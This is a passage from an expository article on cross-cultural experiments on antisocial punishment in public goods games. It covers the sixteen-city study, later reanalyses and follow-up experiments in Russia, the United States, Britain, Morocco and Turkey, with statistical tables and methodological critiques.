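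The second regression, in the right-hand column, adds a separate term for each participant pool, so it in effect compares groups in Athens only with other groups in Athens. The antisocial coefficient shrinks from −2.25 to −1.26 but remains highly significant. More than half of the relationship therefore holds between groups in the same city, where the participants share a country, a language and a legal system. The rest reflects differences between the cities, either in antisocial punishment or in other things that vary with it. The free-rider coefficient hardly changes.

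These are still correlations, because no one assigned antisocial punishment to only some of the groups, and both the punishment and the contributions come from the same game. In a group whose contributions are collapsing, frustrated members may start to punish indiscriminately, which would make antisocial punishment look more damaging than it is. Punishment of free riders probably looks less helpful than it is, because members of groups with many free riders have more reason to punish. Controlling for first-round contributions removes some of this bias by comparing groups that began at the same level, but it cannot account for problems that arose in later rounds.

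### Revenge and other motives

Because punishment was anonymous, a punished free rider could take revenge only blindly, by punishing high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across all participant pools combined, players assigned more antisocial punishment if they had received more punishment points in the previous round, controlling for their own and their targets' contributions. The effect was highly significant.

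| Effect of points received on antisocial punishment in the next round | Number of pools |
|---|---|
| Positive, significant at the 1 per cent level | 7 |
| Positive, weakly significant | 2 |
| Positive, not significant | 6 |
| Negative, not significant | 1 |

The estimate was positive in fifteen of the sixteen pools, which indicates that the overall result did not come from one or two unusual places. The breakdown is not a reliable guide to which cities are vengeful and which are forgiving, because the pools differed greatly in size. An effect that is easy to detect among Samara's 152 participants could go unnoticed among Melbourne's 40. There was also less to explain in pools with very little antisocial punishment.

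Some players may simply be quarrelsome, both punishing others and attracting punishment round after round. Points received would then predict points assigned even if no one was retaliating, so the pattern does not prove revenge either. Herrmann and colleagues call revenge a likely explanation in most participant pools, and they suggest several other motives, which later experimenters have tested more directly.

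Some antisocial punishers may have wanted the target to contribute even more. In most pools, targets who contributed more received less antisocial punishment, as one would expect if punishers were trying to raise contributions they considered too small. Other players may have cared about coming out ahead. Each punishment point cost the target more than the punisher, so it improved the punisher's position relative to the target, even if the target had contributed exactly as much. This might appeal to people who are competitive or enjoy dominating others.

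Low contributors may also have resented high contributors for making everyone else look bad, a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation, or suspected the motives of anyone who seemed too generous. In some bargaining experiments, people reject offers that are better than fair. Players who wanted everyone to behave alike could have punished anyone who contributed more or less than the group usually did.

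The last suggestion is that participants from "collectivist" societies might have been quicker to see the other players, who were all strangers, as outsiders, and to retaliate when an outsider punished them. According to some cross-cultural psychologists, people in these societies have many of their dealings within close-knit networks, while people in "individualistic" societies deal more freely across social groups. Antisocial punishment was higher in countries that score as more collectivist on a widely used index. But the index describes whole countries, so we can't tell from it whether any particular player saw her group as outsiders.

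### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues also looked for features of the societies that might predict how their students punished. They expected that where most people consider free riding unacceptable, players would punish free riders more and be more reluctant to punish people who had done what the norm requires.

To measure these norms, they used the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of residents in many countries answer the same questions. In three of the questions, people rate how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport, all of which resemble free riding on a public good. The ratings run from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), and a higher average gives a country a higher score for what the researchers call norms of civic cooperation. The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and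 9.79, close to the full range of 6.75 to 9.81 across the 81 countries with data.

The scores depend on what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Gächter and colleagues give this as a reason to study cooperation with experiments rather than surveys, since respondents can claim to be cooperative without giving anything up, and few would admit to being selfish. A high score might therefore mean that residents disapprove of fare dodging, or only that they know they are supposed to. The second possibility is less of a problem here, because people who know what they are supposed to say also know the norm.

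The second measure is the World Bank's rule of law indicator. It combines many sources on how much people trust and obey the rules of their society, how well the police, courts and contract enforcement work, and how likely crime and violence are. The scale runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment ranged from −1.23 to 1.96. The researchers reasoned that people who can rely on fair and effective courts learn to avoid revenge, while people who cannot are more used to taking it.

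They then used the two scores to predict how many points a player assigned to each of the others. The analysis adjusted for everyone's contributions, the round and the players' backgrounds, and it treated free riders and other targets separately. Because players assigned no points to most targets, the researchers used Tobit regression, which estimates an underlying inclination to punish that leads to points being assigned only when it rises above zero. The coefficients below describe changes in that inclination, and the changes in points actually assigned are smaller.

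| Predictor | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Civic norms, on their own | +0.41 | −1.09 |
| Rule of law, on its own | +0.16 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| Civic norms, with both in the model | +0.37 | −0.74 |
| Rule of law, with both in the model | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.62 |

Players from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and punished antisocially less, as the researchers had expected. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished antisocially less, but did not clearly differ in how much they punished free riders. When the model includes both measures, going from the lowest score in the sample to the highest on either measure lowers the estimated inclination to punish antisocially by about 2 points.

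If antisocial punishment is lower where the courts work well, informal sanctions may sustain cooperation best in places with good formal institutions. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concluded that informal sanctions complement formal law enforcement, whereas some social scientists hold that people use them as a substitute where law enforcement is missing or works badly. If the two are complements, societies with weak courts are the least able to rely on peer punishment instead. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how students from countries with different institutions behaved in a setting without courts or police.

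The regressions are also less precise than they look. They use tens of thousands of punishment decisions, but all players from one country share the same two scores, so the number of different scores can be no greater than the number of countries, which is fifteen. The standard errors allow for the fact that players in one group influence each other. They do not allow for similarities among groups from the same country, which probably makes the results seem more certain than fifteen countries can justify. (The models that include civic norms also cover fewer people. Each player made 30 punishment decisions, and the 28,200 decisions in those models correspond to 940 of the 1,120 participants.)

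With so few countries, it is also hard to tell which of their features matter. Antisocial punishment varied significantly with several national indicators besides these two and the index of collectivism, and countries with strong courts tend to differ from countries with weak ones in many other ways. Yong (2008), in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, describes a commentary in which the economist Herbert Gintis proposed democracy as the common factor, noting that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment rank high on political rights, civil liberties and press freedom. Yong objected that China ranks low on all of these, yet students in Chengdu punished antisocially less than those in most other cities. Among only fifteen countries, this exception is some evidence against Gintis's proposal, though it does not refute the correlation.

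### From participant pools to societies

Contributions in Boston were three times those in Athens, even though the price of a punishment point, the size of the groups and the return on contributions were the same in both cities. Differences in age and education can't explain much of the gap. The remaining possible causes range from national institutions to how students at a particular university regard one another, and the experimenters could not vary any of them. Gächter and colleagues accept that their approach cannot explain where the differences come from.

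How far the results extend beyond the participants is just as uncertain. The figure for Athens describes 44 undergraduates. Treating it as a figure for Greece assumes that they resemble Greeks in general, or at least that they differ from other Greeks in the same way as Boston's students differ from other Americans. Recruiting similar students everywhere made the pools easier to compare but less representative of their own countries. Gächter and colleagues point out that every society contains social groups that may differ a good deal in how they cooperate.

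Only Switzerland had two subject pools. Students in Zurich and St Gallen contributed similar amounts, 16.2 and 16.7 tokens with punishment and 9.3 and 10.1 without. This is mildly reassuring, although two German-speaking university cities in a small country are a weak test. For the other fourteen countries, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the city or university. Herrmann and colleagues have since published the individual decisions in *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies* (2017), and other researchers have used the data to dispute some of the original conclusions.

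## Reanalyses of the sixteen-city data

Researchers who have reanalysed the sixteen-city data mostly accept Herrmann and colleagues' central finding that students in some cities punished antisocially far more than students in others. They have disputed who assigned this punishment and why, how it affected its recipients, and which features of a society are associated with it.

### Cultural areas, cities and groups

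Two years after the original paper, Gächter and the same two coauthors asked how much of the variation in contributions was associated with culture and how much with particular groups and individuals. They sorted the cities into six areas, mostly following a map that the social scientists Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker had based on World Values Survey answers. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

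| Area | Cities | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Europe | Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, St Gallen | 10.1 | 16.4 |
| English-speaking | Boston, Nottingham, Melbourne | 7.3 | 15.9 |
| Confucian | Seoul, Chengdu | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Orthodox and ex-Communist | Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Arabic-speaking | Muscat, Riyadh | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Southern Europe | Athens, Istanbul | 5.8 | 6.5 |

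Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman were not on the map. The economists paired Greece with Turkey because Turkey was the third closest to Greece of 71 countries on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's four cultural dimensions.

If culture matters, cities in the same area should resemble each other more than cities in different areas. Antisocial punishment fit this pattern. It differed strongly between the six areas, while cities within the same area differed significantly in only one of them. Contributions in the games with punishment fit the pattern less well, because they differed significantly within Protestant Europe and among the English-speaking cities.

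The economists then divided the variation in contributions among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural area | 3.9% | 21.3% |
| Group | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Individual | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Round | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 43.4% | 28.9% |

Cultural area mattered more than five times as much once players could punish. Even then it accounted for less of the variation than the particular group a player was in. (The individual shares are somewhat inflated. When the economists simulated completely random contributions, differences between individuals still accounted for 7.5 per cent of the variation, while cultural areas accounted for almost none.)

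This breakdown does not treat cities separately, so it counts the gap between Boston and Melbourne as a difference between groups. This omission has little effect. In the game with punishment, differences between the six areas account for about nine tenths of the variation between the sixteen city averages, whereas sorting the cities into six sets at random would account for only about a third. Differences between cities in the same area therefore make up only about 2 per cent of all the variation in contributions.

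The original differences are thus unlikely to be quirks of particular universities. But the six areas also differ in income, courts and political history, so the result does not show that culture, by which the economists mean inherited beliefs and values, caused the differences.

### How targets responded

Punished players did not know who had punished them, so they usually could not tell whether the punishment was antisocial. Fu and Putterman therefore asked whether perverse punishment, which is defined relative to the group average, better predicts lower contributions.

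The table gives the estimated change in players' contributions from one round to the next, in tokens per punishment point they had just received. It lists the four possible combinations separately.

| Target compared with average | Target compared with punisher | All pools | Eight least antisocial pools | Eight most antisocial pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Gave less (prosocial) | +0.62 | +0.94 | +0.45 |
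| Below | Gave as much or more (antisocial) | +0.23 | +0.93 | +0.23 |
| At or above | Gave less (prosocial) | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.30 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| At or above | Gave as much or more (antisocial) | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.38 |

Antisocial punishment was associated with lower contributions only when it was also perverse. Targets of antisocial punishment who had given less than the average tended to give more in the next round, as in the earlier hypothetical case of the player who gave 4 tokens and received punishment points from one who gave 2. A model that uses only the perverse category fits the data slightly better than one that uses only the antisocial category. The two kinds of punishment still overlap heavily, and their shares have a rank correlation of 0.93 across the sixteen pools.

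Fu and Putterman also checked whether the spread of contributions within groups could explain the differences between cities. They looked at opportunities to punish a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as the punisher. These made up 11.8 per cent of all opportunities in the eight most antisocial pools and 5.8 per cent in the others. But players in those eight pools also punished in a larger share of these cases (28.5 per cent against 16.5), so opportunity is only part of the explanation.

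Some of the apparent effect of punishment on its targets is not due to punishment, because the highest contributors in a group tended to give less in the next round, and the lowest more, whether or not they were punished. After allowing for this, Fu and Putterman still found that each point of perverse punishment was associated with a 0.20-token drop in contributions across all pools. In the eight least antisocial pools, the drop was not distinguishable from zero.

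Sylwester and colleagues had already reported, from the original paper's estimates, that receiving antisocial punishment was not associated with lower contributions afterwards in 12 of the 16 pools. The exceptions were Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. They suggest that some targets assumed the punishment points came from a cooperator and were deserved.

Antisocial punishment may still have affected its targets in the other twelve cities. Fu and Putterman's estimates for single pools are negative in twelve cities but significant at the 5 per cent level in only five (Bonn, Minsk, Istanbul, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat). When perverse punishment replaces antisocial punishment in the analysis, the number of significant drops rises to eight, seven of them in the eight most antisocial pools. In Nottingham, perverse punishment went with a significant rise. The count depends on the definition and the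 statistical model, and a pool of 40 or 50 students is often too small to reveal an effect of a few tenths of a token.

In *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, Bryson, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) report that nearly 80 per cent of players who received no punishment gave the same amount in the next round. Only about 40 per cent of players who received antisocial punishment did so, and the rest were about as likely to give more as to give less. Antisocial punishment seems to have affected how steadily people gave more than how much they gave. This weakens the simplest causal explanation, in which people who are punished for giving a lot respond by giving less.

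Antisocial punishment could still lower a group's contributions by weakening deterrence. Fu and Putterman's results fit this explanation well. In the eight most antisocial pools, each point of prosocial punishment was associated with a rise of 0.37 to 0.96 tokens in the target's next contribution. In the other eight, the rise was 0.96 to 1.64 tokens. Melbourne's estimate, the lowest in the second set, is slightly above Samara's, the highest in the first. Fu and Putterman's appendix also suggests why low contributors might have taken punishment more seriously in some places. In the most cooperative pools, a low contributor who assumed that her punishment came from someone who had contributed more would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in less cooperative pools.

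Antisocial punishment could have a large effect on a group even if the players who receive it respond weakly. Players may also contribute less from the start because they expect to be punished this way, and the responses of those punished would not capture that reduction.

### Whether the same people punish free riders and cooperators

Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, looked for a hostile minority that attacks generous people, a pattern the term "antisocial punishment" may suggest. The analysis used the absolute size of each contribution, without comparing it with the punisher's contribution or the group average. People who gave more did not receive more punishment in any city. Each additional token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment, and the relationship was significant everywhere except Riyadh and Muscat.

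In many cities, people who contributed more were no more likely to punish than people who contributed less. Players who gave nothing punished one another, though less often than full contributors punished them, and they punished full contributors less often still. Since punishing an equal contributor counts as antisocial, some of the antisocial punishment in the sixteen-city data is free riders punishing free riders, which is much less puzzling than free riders punishing people whose contributions they benefit from. Andrews presents this as an addition to the original analysis, which it does not contradict.

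Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, tested whether the same individuals punished both low and high contributors. They compared each target's contribution with the group's median. Players punished someone below the median in 46 per cent of opportunities, someone above it in 18 per cent, and someone exactly at it in 8 per cent.

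Within a group, players who punished low contributors more often also tended to punish high contributors more often. The average correlation was 0.29, and it was positive in all sixteen cities, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. Only 182 of the 280 groups had enough variation to calculate it. A player's contributions in the game without punishment did not predict how often she later punished low contributors. Confused participants who assigned points to anyone could also produce a positive correlation, but they would not have spared median contributors so consistently.

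Eriksson and colleagues added an experiment with 160 participants in Sweden. In part of it, another group member decided how much of a player's endowment went to the public good, so a high contribution helped the group at the player's expense. Among people who had punished low contributors but never high ones in the ordinary game, 60 per cent punished the other member at least once for choosing a high contribution on their behalf, while 37 per cent punished a low one. Many people who looked like altruistic punishers in the ordinary game were apparently not trying to help the group.

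Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, used a statistical model to sort the participants into three types. They classed 17.7 per cent as people who never punished, 30.3 per cent as people who punished both free riders and cooperators, and the rest as people who punished only free riders. The model did not produce a type that punished only cooperators.

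Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, allowed for that fourth type and compared how common each was in different cities.

| Participants who punished | Boston | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 11% |
| Only people who gave less than they did | 45% | 10% |
| People who gave less and people who gave as much or more | 10% | 55% |
| Only people who gave as much or more | 4% | 24% |

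Suleiman and Samid call people in the third row "norm-keepers" and suggest that they enforce a norm of mediocrity by punishing anyone who contributes more or less than they do. They stress that few people punished only cooperators. This holds for most pools, but in Athens 24 per cent of participants fell into this group, a figure calculated as the remainder after the other three types.

The percentages also make the types look more reliable than they are. Each player made thirty punishment decisions, so someone who mostly punished free riders could be classed as a norm-keeper because she assigned a few punishment points to a player who had contributed the same amount as she had. Full contributors can punish antisocially only by punishing one another, so they are likely to fall in the first two rows whatever their attitudes.

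Suleiman and Samid also claim that punishment raises contributions mainly by encouraging cooperators and does little to deter free riders. In the sixteen-city data, the people in the first two rows increased their contributions most when the game with punishment began. Most of the increase came in its first round, before anyone could have been punished. The timing suggests that people responded to the prospect of punishment, but that prospect could also have deterred free riders. Since the types depend on how people behaved in the game with punishment, free riders who contributed because of the threat would be counted as cooperators. The same problem affects the strong correlation (0.86) that Suleiman and Samid report between a city's contributions and its share of punishers who target only free riders.

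### The dispute over revenge

Herrmann and colleagues treated revenge as a likely motive because, across all pools combined, players assigned more antisocial punishment after being punished themselves. Suleiman and Samid object that the separate pools do not support this as a general explanation. Of the eight pools with high antisocial punishment and low or moderate contributions, only Samara and Seoul showed a significant relationship at the 5 per cent level. The relationship was also significant in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St Gallen, where there was little antisocial punishment. If revenge were the main cause, it should be easiest to detect where antisocial punishment was high, as in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh.

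Samara and Seoul were also the largest of those eight pools, so small samples may explain some of the missing relationships. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, since Boston and Nottingham had only 14 groups each.

To test more directly whether antisocial punishment is revenge, Suleiman and Samid ran the game with 192 students at the University of Haifa. Everyone played six rounds with punishment and then six without. In the partners treatment, 18 groups stayed together, and in the strangers treatment nobody met the same person twice. Punished players in the strangers treatment could not retaliate against their punishers, so if antisocial punishment were revenge, there should have been less of it in that treatment.

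Partners and strangers spent about the same on punishing cooperators, although strangers spent more than partners on punishing free riders (1.29 tokens per opportunity against 0.72). Players in neither treatment punished cooperators more after receiving points in the previous round.

The second result is stronger evidence against the revenge explanation. Angry players might punish new group members who had done nothing to them, which would keep antisocial punishment high among strangers, but if revenge were the motive, they would still punish more after receiving points. The comparison between treatments is also imprecise. Players in a strangers session all influence one another, so the treatment provides only five independent observations, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the treatments don't differ.

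Suleiman and Samid also argue that most people who punished high contributors do not fit the picture of vengeful free riders, because they punished low contributors too and contributed about half their endowment. This argument is weaker, since someone who punishes a free rider in one round, is punished, and retaliates against a high contributor in the next would count as a norm-keeper. Their analysis of Zurich shows something like this. Players there refrained from punishing in 47 per cent of cases after being punished, compared with 73 per cent otherwise, and the share who punished only cooperators rose by 14 percentage points. In Haifa, the shift was mostly towards punishing free riders, or both free riders and cooperators.

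Revenge probably contributed to antisocial punishment in some cities, including several where such punishment was rare. It cannot explain all antisocial punishment because, as Bryson and colleagues point out, some players punished antisocially in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The evidence that revenge explains the high levels in Athens, Muscat or Riyadh is poor.

### Sixteen cities and many national indicators

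The national correlates of antisocial punishment are open to similar doubts. Besides civic norms and the rule of law, Herrmann and colleagues examined income per head, democracy, four of Hofstede's cultural dimensions and two scales of values from the World Values Survey. In Sylwester and colleagues' summary of the results, antisocial punishment was higher in poorer and less democratic countries, and in countries where people accept large inequalities of power or value economic and physical security over self-expression.

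So many significant correlations are unlikely to all be due to chance, but the data can hardly separate the ten variables' effects. A regression containing all ten would have to estimate eleven coefficients, including the intercept, from only fifteen countries. The choice of which two or three variables to emphasise therefore rests mostly on theory. Sylwester and colleagues argue that if people punish cooperators to gain dominance, it is reasonable to emphasise inequality of power and the concern with security instead of civic norms and the rule of law.

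Even fifteen overstates the number of independent cases, because cities in the same cultural area behaved so similarly that each area may count as little more than one case. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 with fifteen independent observations and stronger than 0.8 with six. Any measure that separates northern Europe, the English-speaking countries and East Asia from the rest will correlate with antisocial punishment, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

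Bryson and colleagues tested whether antisocial punishment was related to how players behaved in the game without punishment. They counted the people in each pool who gave all 20 tokens in the first round and those who gave nothing. Full contributors averaged 20 per cent of a pool and free riders 10 per cent, and the share of full contributors varied much more between cities. Pools with more full contributors had less antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.62), while the share of free riders was not significantly correlated with it (−0.20). On this evidence, societies differ much more in how many people are prepared to trust strangers completely than in how many exploit them.

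The contrast between the two correlations is uncertain. With sixteen pools, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.18 for the first and from about −0.63 to +0.33 for the second, so the data are compatible with free riders mattering as much as full contributors.

Bryson and colleagues think people punish partly to gain status, and hold back when they regard the others as members of their own group. A full contribution might signal that the contributor sees the others as fellow members. In support, they report less antisocial punishment in groups that included a full contributor, whereas having a complete free rider made no difference. But they acknowledge that people who expect antisocial punishment may be less willing to contribute everything in the first place.

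The direction of causation is also uncertain for the national indicators. Bryson and colleagues identify income per head and the rule of law as the strongest correlates, and note that a readiness to punish cooperators could hold back an economy or weaken the rule of law. Affluence might also make it safer to trust strangers. They think each probably reinforces the other, but a single round of experiments in sixteen cities could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

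## Later experiments comparing societies and social groups

Players in the sixteen-city experiment spent twenty rounds together, so the antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat may have resulted as much from what happened in those rounds as from attitudes the participants brought with them. Several later experiments let each group play only one round with punishment. Players then have no earlier punishment to avenge and no later round in which they could profit from pushing others to give more. If people in some societies still punish high contributors, they must have other reasons.

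### One-shot games in Russia and Switzerland

Gächter and Herrmann's *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (2009) includes one-shot games from four cities in Russia and Switzerland. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, by Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), summarizes the result: the Russian participants punished antisocially and the Swiss hardly did. Contributions in the game with punishment were also higher in Switzerland. Repeated games in Zurich, St Gallen and Samara had already shown the same contrast. Because it also appears in one-shot games, it does not seem to depend on feuds that build up over several rounds.

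Gächter and Herrmann also ran a large one-shot experiment within Russia. *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (2006) compared older and younger people from towns and villages, mostly in and around the city of Kursk. They recruited in factories, on the street and on public transport as well as at universities, and kept data from 566 people. Participants played in groups of three, with 20 tokens each, an MPCR of 0.5 and a punishment ratio of 1:3. Each group played one round with punishment and one without, in an order that varied between groups. Participants learned about the second round only after the first.

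For each game, the table shows contributions from the groups that played it first. The last two columns give the average number of points a player assigned to another member who had given less than she had, and to one who had not.

| Participants | Number | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Points for a lower contributor | Points for an equal or higher contributor |
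|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 30 or older | 185 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| Rural, 30 or older | 92 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 2.26 | 0.79 |
| Urban, under 30 | 140 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| Rural, under 30 | 149 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 1.53 | 1.08 |

The option to punish did not significantly raise contributions in any of the four subject pools. Older city dwellers' punishment of people who contributed as much as they did or more was 78 per cent as severe as their punishment of people who contributed less. The figure was 70 per cent for younger villagers, 39 per cent for younger city dwellers and 35 per cent for older villagers. It was 23 per cent for the Zurich students in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment.

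These figures allow a rough calculation of how much low contributors had to fear. With an MPCR of 0.5, withholding a token saves half a token. Among older city dwellers, a member who gave less than the other two received about 0.35 more points from each of them than she would have received for giving as much as they did or more. That cost her about 2 tokens altogether, which she could save by withholding 4. Among older villagers the difference cost about 9 tokens, or as much as she could save by withholding 18. It came to 5.5 tokens among younger city dwellers and 2.7 among younger villagers. (The calculation treats all shortfalls alike, although in three of the pools larger ones attracted more points.)

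Contributions were somewhat higher with punishment than without in the two pools where the difference was large, and somewhat lower in the two where it was small. Weakened deterrence would produce this pattern, but chance could too, since there are only four pools and none of the changes is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Average earnings were lower with punishment in every group. Older city dwellers earned 24.7 tokens in the round without punishment and 13.7 in the round with it, a loss of about 45 per cent. The loss was similar among older villagers, 40 per cent among younger villagers and 29 per cent among younger city dwellers, compared with 14 per cent among the Zurich students.

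Groups that began without punishment could punish in the second round, but their contributions fell in every pool except the older villagers. People who had given at least the median amount cut their contributions substantially, while those who had given less did not raise theirs. High contributors might have given less in a second round anyway, so comparing groups that began with punishment to those that began without it is the better test of punishment's effect.

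### Students, older adults and villagers

The younger city dwellers were mostly undergraduates, and their punishment was the most similar to that of students in Western experiments. Older residents of the same area gave twice as many punishment points as the younger ones to people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Comparing only students, as the sixteen-city experiment did, could therefore understate the amount of antisocial punishment in a society.

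The older participants differed from the students in upbringing as well as in age and education. Gächter and Herrmann set the boundary at 30 because people born before 1970 had grown up under an ideology of putting the group first and were already adults when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. This upbringing does not explain the antisocial punishment well, because older villagers punished antisocially less than younger ones did, even though collective farms had dominated village life.

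Place of residence had no consistent effect on antisocial punishment, which was higher in the city among older people but higher in the countryside among younger people. The comparison among younger people is also partly between regions, because the researchers found only 42 young volunteers in the villages around Kursk and recruited the rest in Ust-Kinel, near Samara.

When Gächter and Herrmann adjusted for these and other characteristics together, rural and older participants contributed more than urban and younger ones in both games. Punishment was largely unrelated to social background, except that highly educated people and members of at least one voluntary civic organisation were more likely to punish antisocially. The result for members seems to conflict with the finding that antisocial punishment is lower in countries with strong norms of civic cooperation. They can both be true,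 because joining an association is different from disapproving of tax evasion, and a relationship between countries need not hold between individuals within one country.

This version of the paper calls the punishment of equal or higher contributors "spiteful", a word dropped from the 2011 journal article. The experiment rules out revenge for earlier punishment, because each participant had only one opportunity to punish. But it cannot establish spite, because a low contributor might have punished high contributors because she expected them to punish her.

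### Separating attitudes from beliefs

A person may contribute little because she does not want to cooperate, or because she expects the others to contribute little and doesn't want them to exploit her. Her contribution alone does not show which reason applies. Weber and colleagues measured willingness to cooperate and expectations about others separately among students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, with between 80 and 106 participants in each country. They chose two culturally similar countries, the United States and Britain, and two that are culturally distant from both. On an index of cultural distance covering 80 countries, Britain is the sixth closest to the United States, Turkey the 47th and Morocco the 59th.

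The participants played one round of the standard game without punishment. Each first made an ordinary contribution. To measure her attitude to cooperation, she then filled in a table stating how much she would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, 2 tokens and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the experimenters used the table instead of the ordinary contribution to calculate the payoffs, so participants had a reason to fill it in honestly. Finally, to measure beliefs, the experimenters asked each participant to guess the others' average contribution and paid her extra if she was right or nearly right.

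The researchers predicted a participant's ordinary contribution by looking up her guess in her table. If she guessed that the others would average 8 tokens, and had written that she would give 4 in that case, the predicted contribution was 4. Someone in another country might fill in an identical table but expect the others to average 12, and her predicted contribution would be higher even though her attitude was the same. Weber and colleagues call this the ABC approach, because an attitude (*a*) applied to a belief (*b*) yields a contribution (*c*).

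The method worked about equally well in all four countries, with an accuracy above 61 per cent in each. When it was wrong, it tended to predict contributions that were too low. Beliefs also influenced contributions beyond what the tables implied. In the American and British samples, each extra token of predicted contribution was associated with about 0.5 more tokens actually contributed, and each extra token that people expected others to contribute was associated with another 0.3.

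Attitudes were broadly similar across the four countries. Conditional cooperators were the most common type in each, and their share did not differ significantly. But American and British participants wrote that they would add 0.44 tokens on average for each extra token the others gave, compared with only 0.29 for Moroccan and Turkish participants.

The next table compares how many tokens participants gave with how many they expected from the others. It includes a second game with punishment, which everyone played in a new group without knowing the results of the first.

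| | United States | Britain | Morocco | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from others, no punishment | 8.9 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Contributed, no punishment | 7.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Expected from others, punishment | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Contributed, punishment | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

In the simulation by Weber and colleagues, differences in beliefs account for less than half of the gap in cooperation between the two pairs of countries. This doesn't support their conclusion that beliefs account for most of the differences. In the game without punishment, beliefs account for 37 per cent of the gap and attitudes for 14 per cent. In the game with punishment, the shares are 38 and 5 per cent. About half the gap is unexplained in the first game and more than half in the second, so something else matters at least as much as beliefs.

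The explanation also fits Morocco much better than Turkey. Moroccan participants expected little from the others and gave little. Turkish participants expected about as much as Americans did in the game without punishment, yet gave 1.4 tokens less. They also overestimated what other Turkish participants would give by nearly 3 tokens.

### Expected punishment and actual punishment

In the second game, players could assign each other up to 5 points, at a punishment ratio of 1:2. Average contributions rose significantly in the United States and Britain but not in Morocco or Turkey. The sixteen-city experiment had also found that punishment raised contributions in only some countries. This time antisocial punishment cannot have caused the difference, because participants in all four countries assigned very few points to people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Antisocial punishment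 was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey, and slightly but significantly higher in the United States and Britain.

People in the two pairs of countries also did not differ significantly in how hard they punished lower contributors, but participants did differ by country in how much punishment they expected. When asked how many points they thought the others would assign them, Moroccans expected significantly less punishment for low contributions than participants in the other three countries. Americans and Britons expected more punishment than occurred.

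Their contributions also followed their beliefs more closely once punishment was possible. In the American and British samples, participants contributed 0.83 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others, holding the predicted contribution constant, compared with 0.30 in the first game. Weber and colleagues suggest that people tried to avoid punishment by matching what they expected others to give. In Morocco and Turkey, the corresponding increase was only about 0.35 tokens.

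The evidence on expectations is limited because participants stated how much punishment they expected after they had contributed and seen what everyone else gave. Their answers may differ from what they expected when they decided how much to contribute. Expected punishment also explains the results in Turkey less well, since it was not unusually low there and contributions still did not rise.

### Why the results differ from those of the sixteen cities

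In the sixteen-city experiment, antisocial punishment was common in Istanbul and in both Arabic-speaking cities. Weber and colleagues had expected more of it in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain. They point to motives that make sense in a repeated game but not in a single round, including revenge and wanting to make moderately high contributors give even more.

Removing these motives may be enough to explain the change in Turkey, but it cannot be the general explanation, because Russian participants did punish antisocially in one-shot games. The Russian games also allowed low contributors to pre-emptively punish people they expected to punish them. The game in the four countries allowed this too, since players assigned their points after seeing the contributions, but hardly anyone did so.

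Punishment was also less effective in the four-country experiment. Each token spent on it reduced the target's earnings by 2 tokens, compared with 3 around Kursk and in the sixteen cities, so the punisher gained only 1 token relative to her target instead of 2. If some antisocial punishers want to earn more than others, they had less reason to punish in the four-country experiment. The lower ratio might also have discouraged prosocial punishment, but people who punish free riders out of anger may care less about relative earnings.

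The participants' experience before punishing may also have mattered. In most of the sixteen cities, groups had seen contributions fall before they could punish. Weber and colleagues formed new groups and withheld the results of the first game, so nobody entered the second game with a grievance from the first. The Turkish participants overestimated one another's contributions by nearly 3 tokens, which they would have discovered in the first round of a repeated game. Such disappointment might provoke indiscriminate punishment, but the experiment did not test this. Earlier disappointment was unnecessary in the Russian experiment, where participants punished in much the same way whether or not they had already played a round without punishment.

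Finally, the two experiments sampled different people. The sixteen-city experiment did not include Morocco, and the Turkish students all attended one university, Istanbul Bilgi. The new results show that a society's level of antisocial punishment in one game is a poor guide to its level in another, but with fewer than 90 participants in each of these countries, they do not overturn the old results for Turks or Arabic speakers in general. Further experiments would have to vary repetition, the price of punishment and the choice of participants one at a time within the same pools to find out which is responsible for the difference.

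### Third parties in Britain and India

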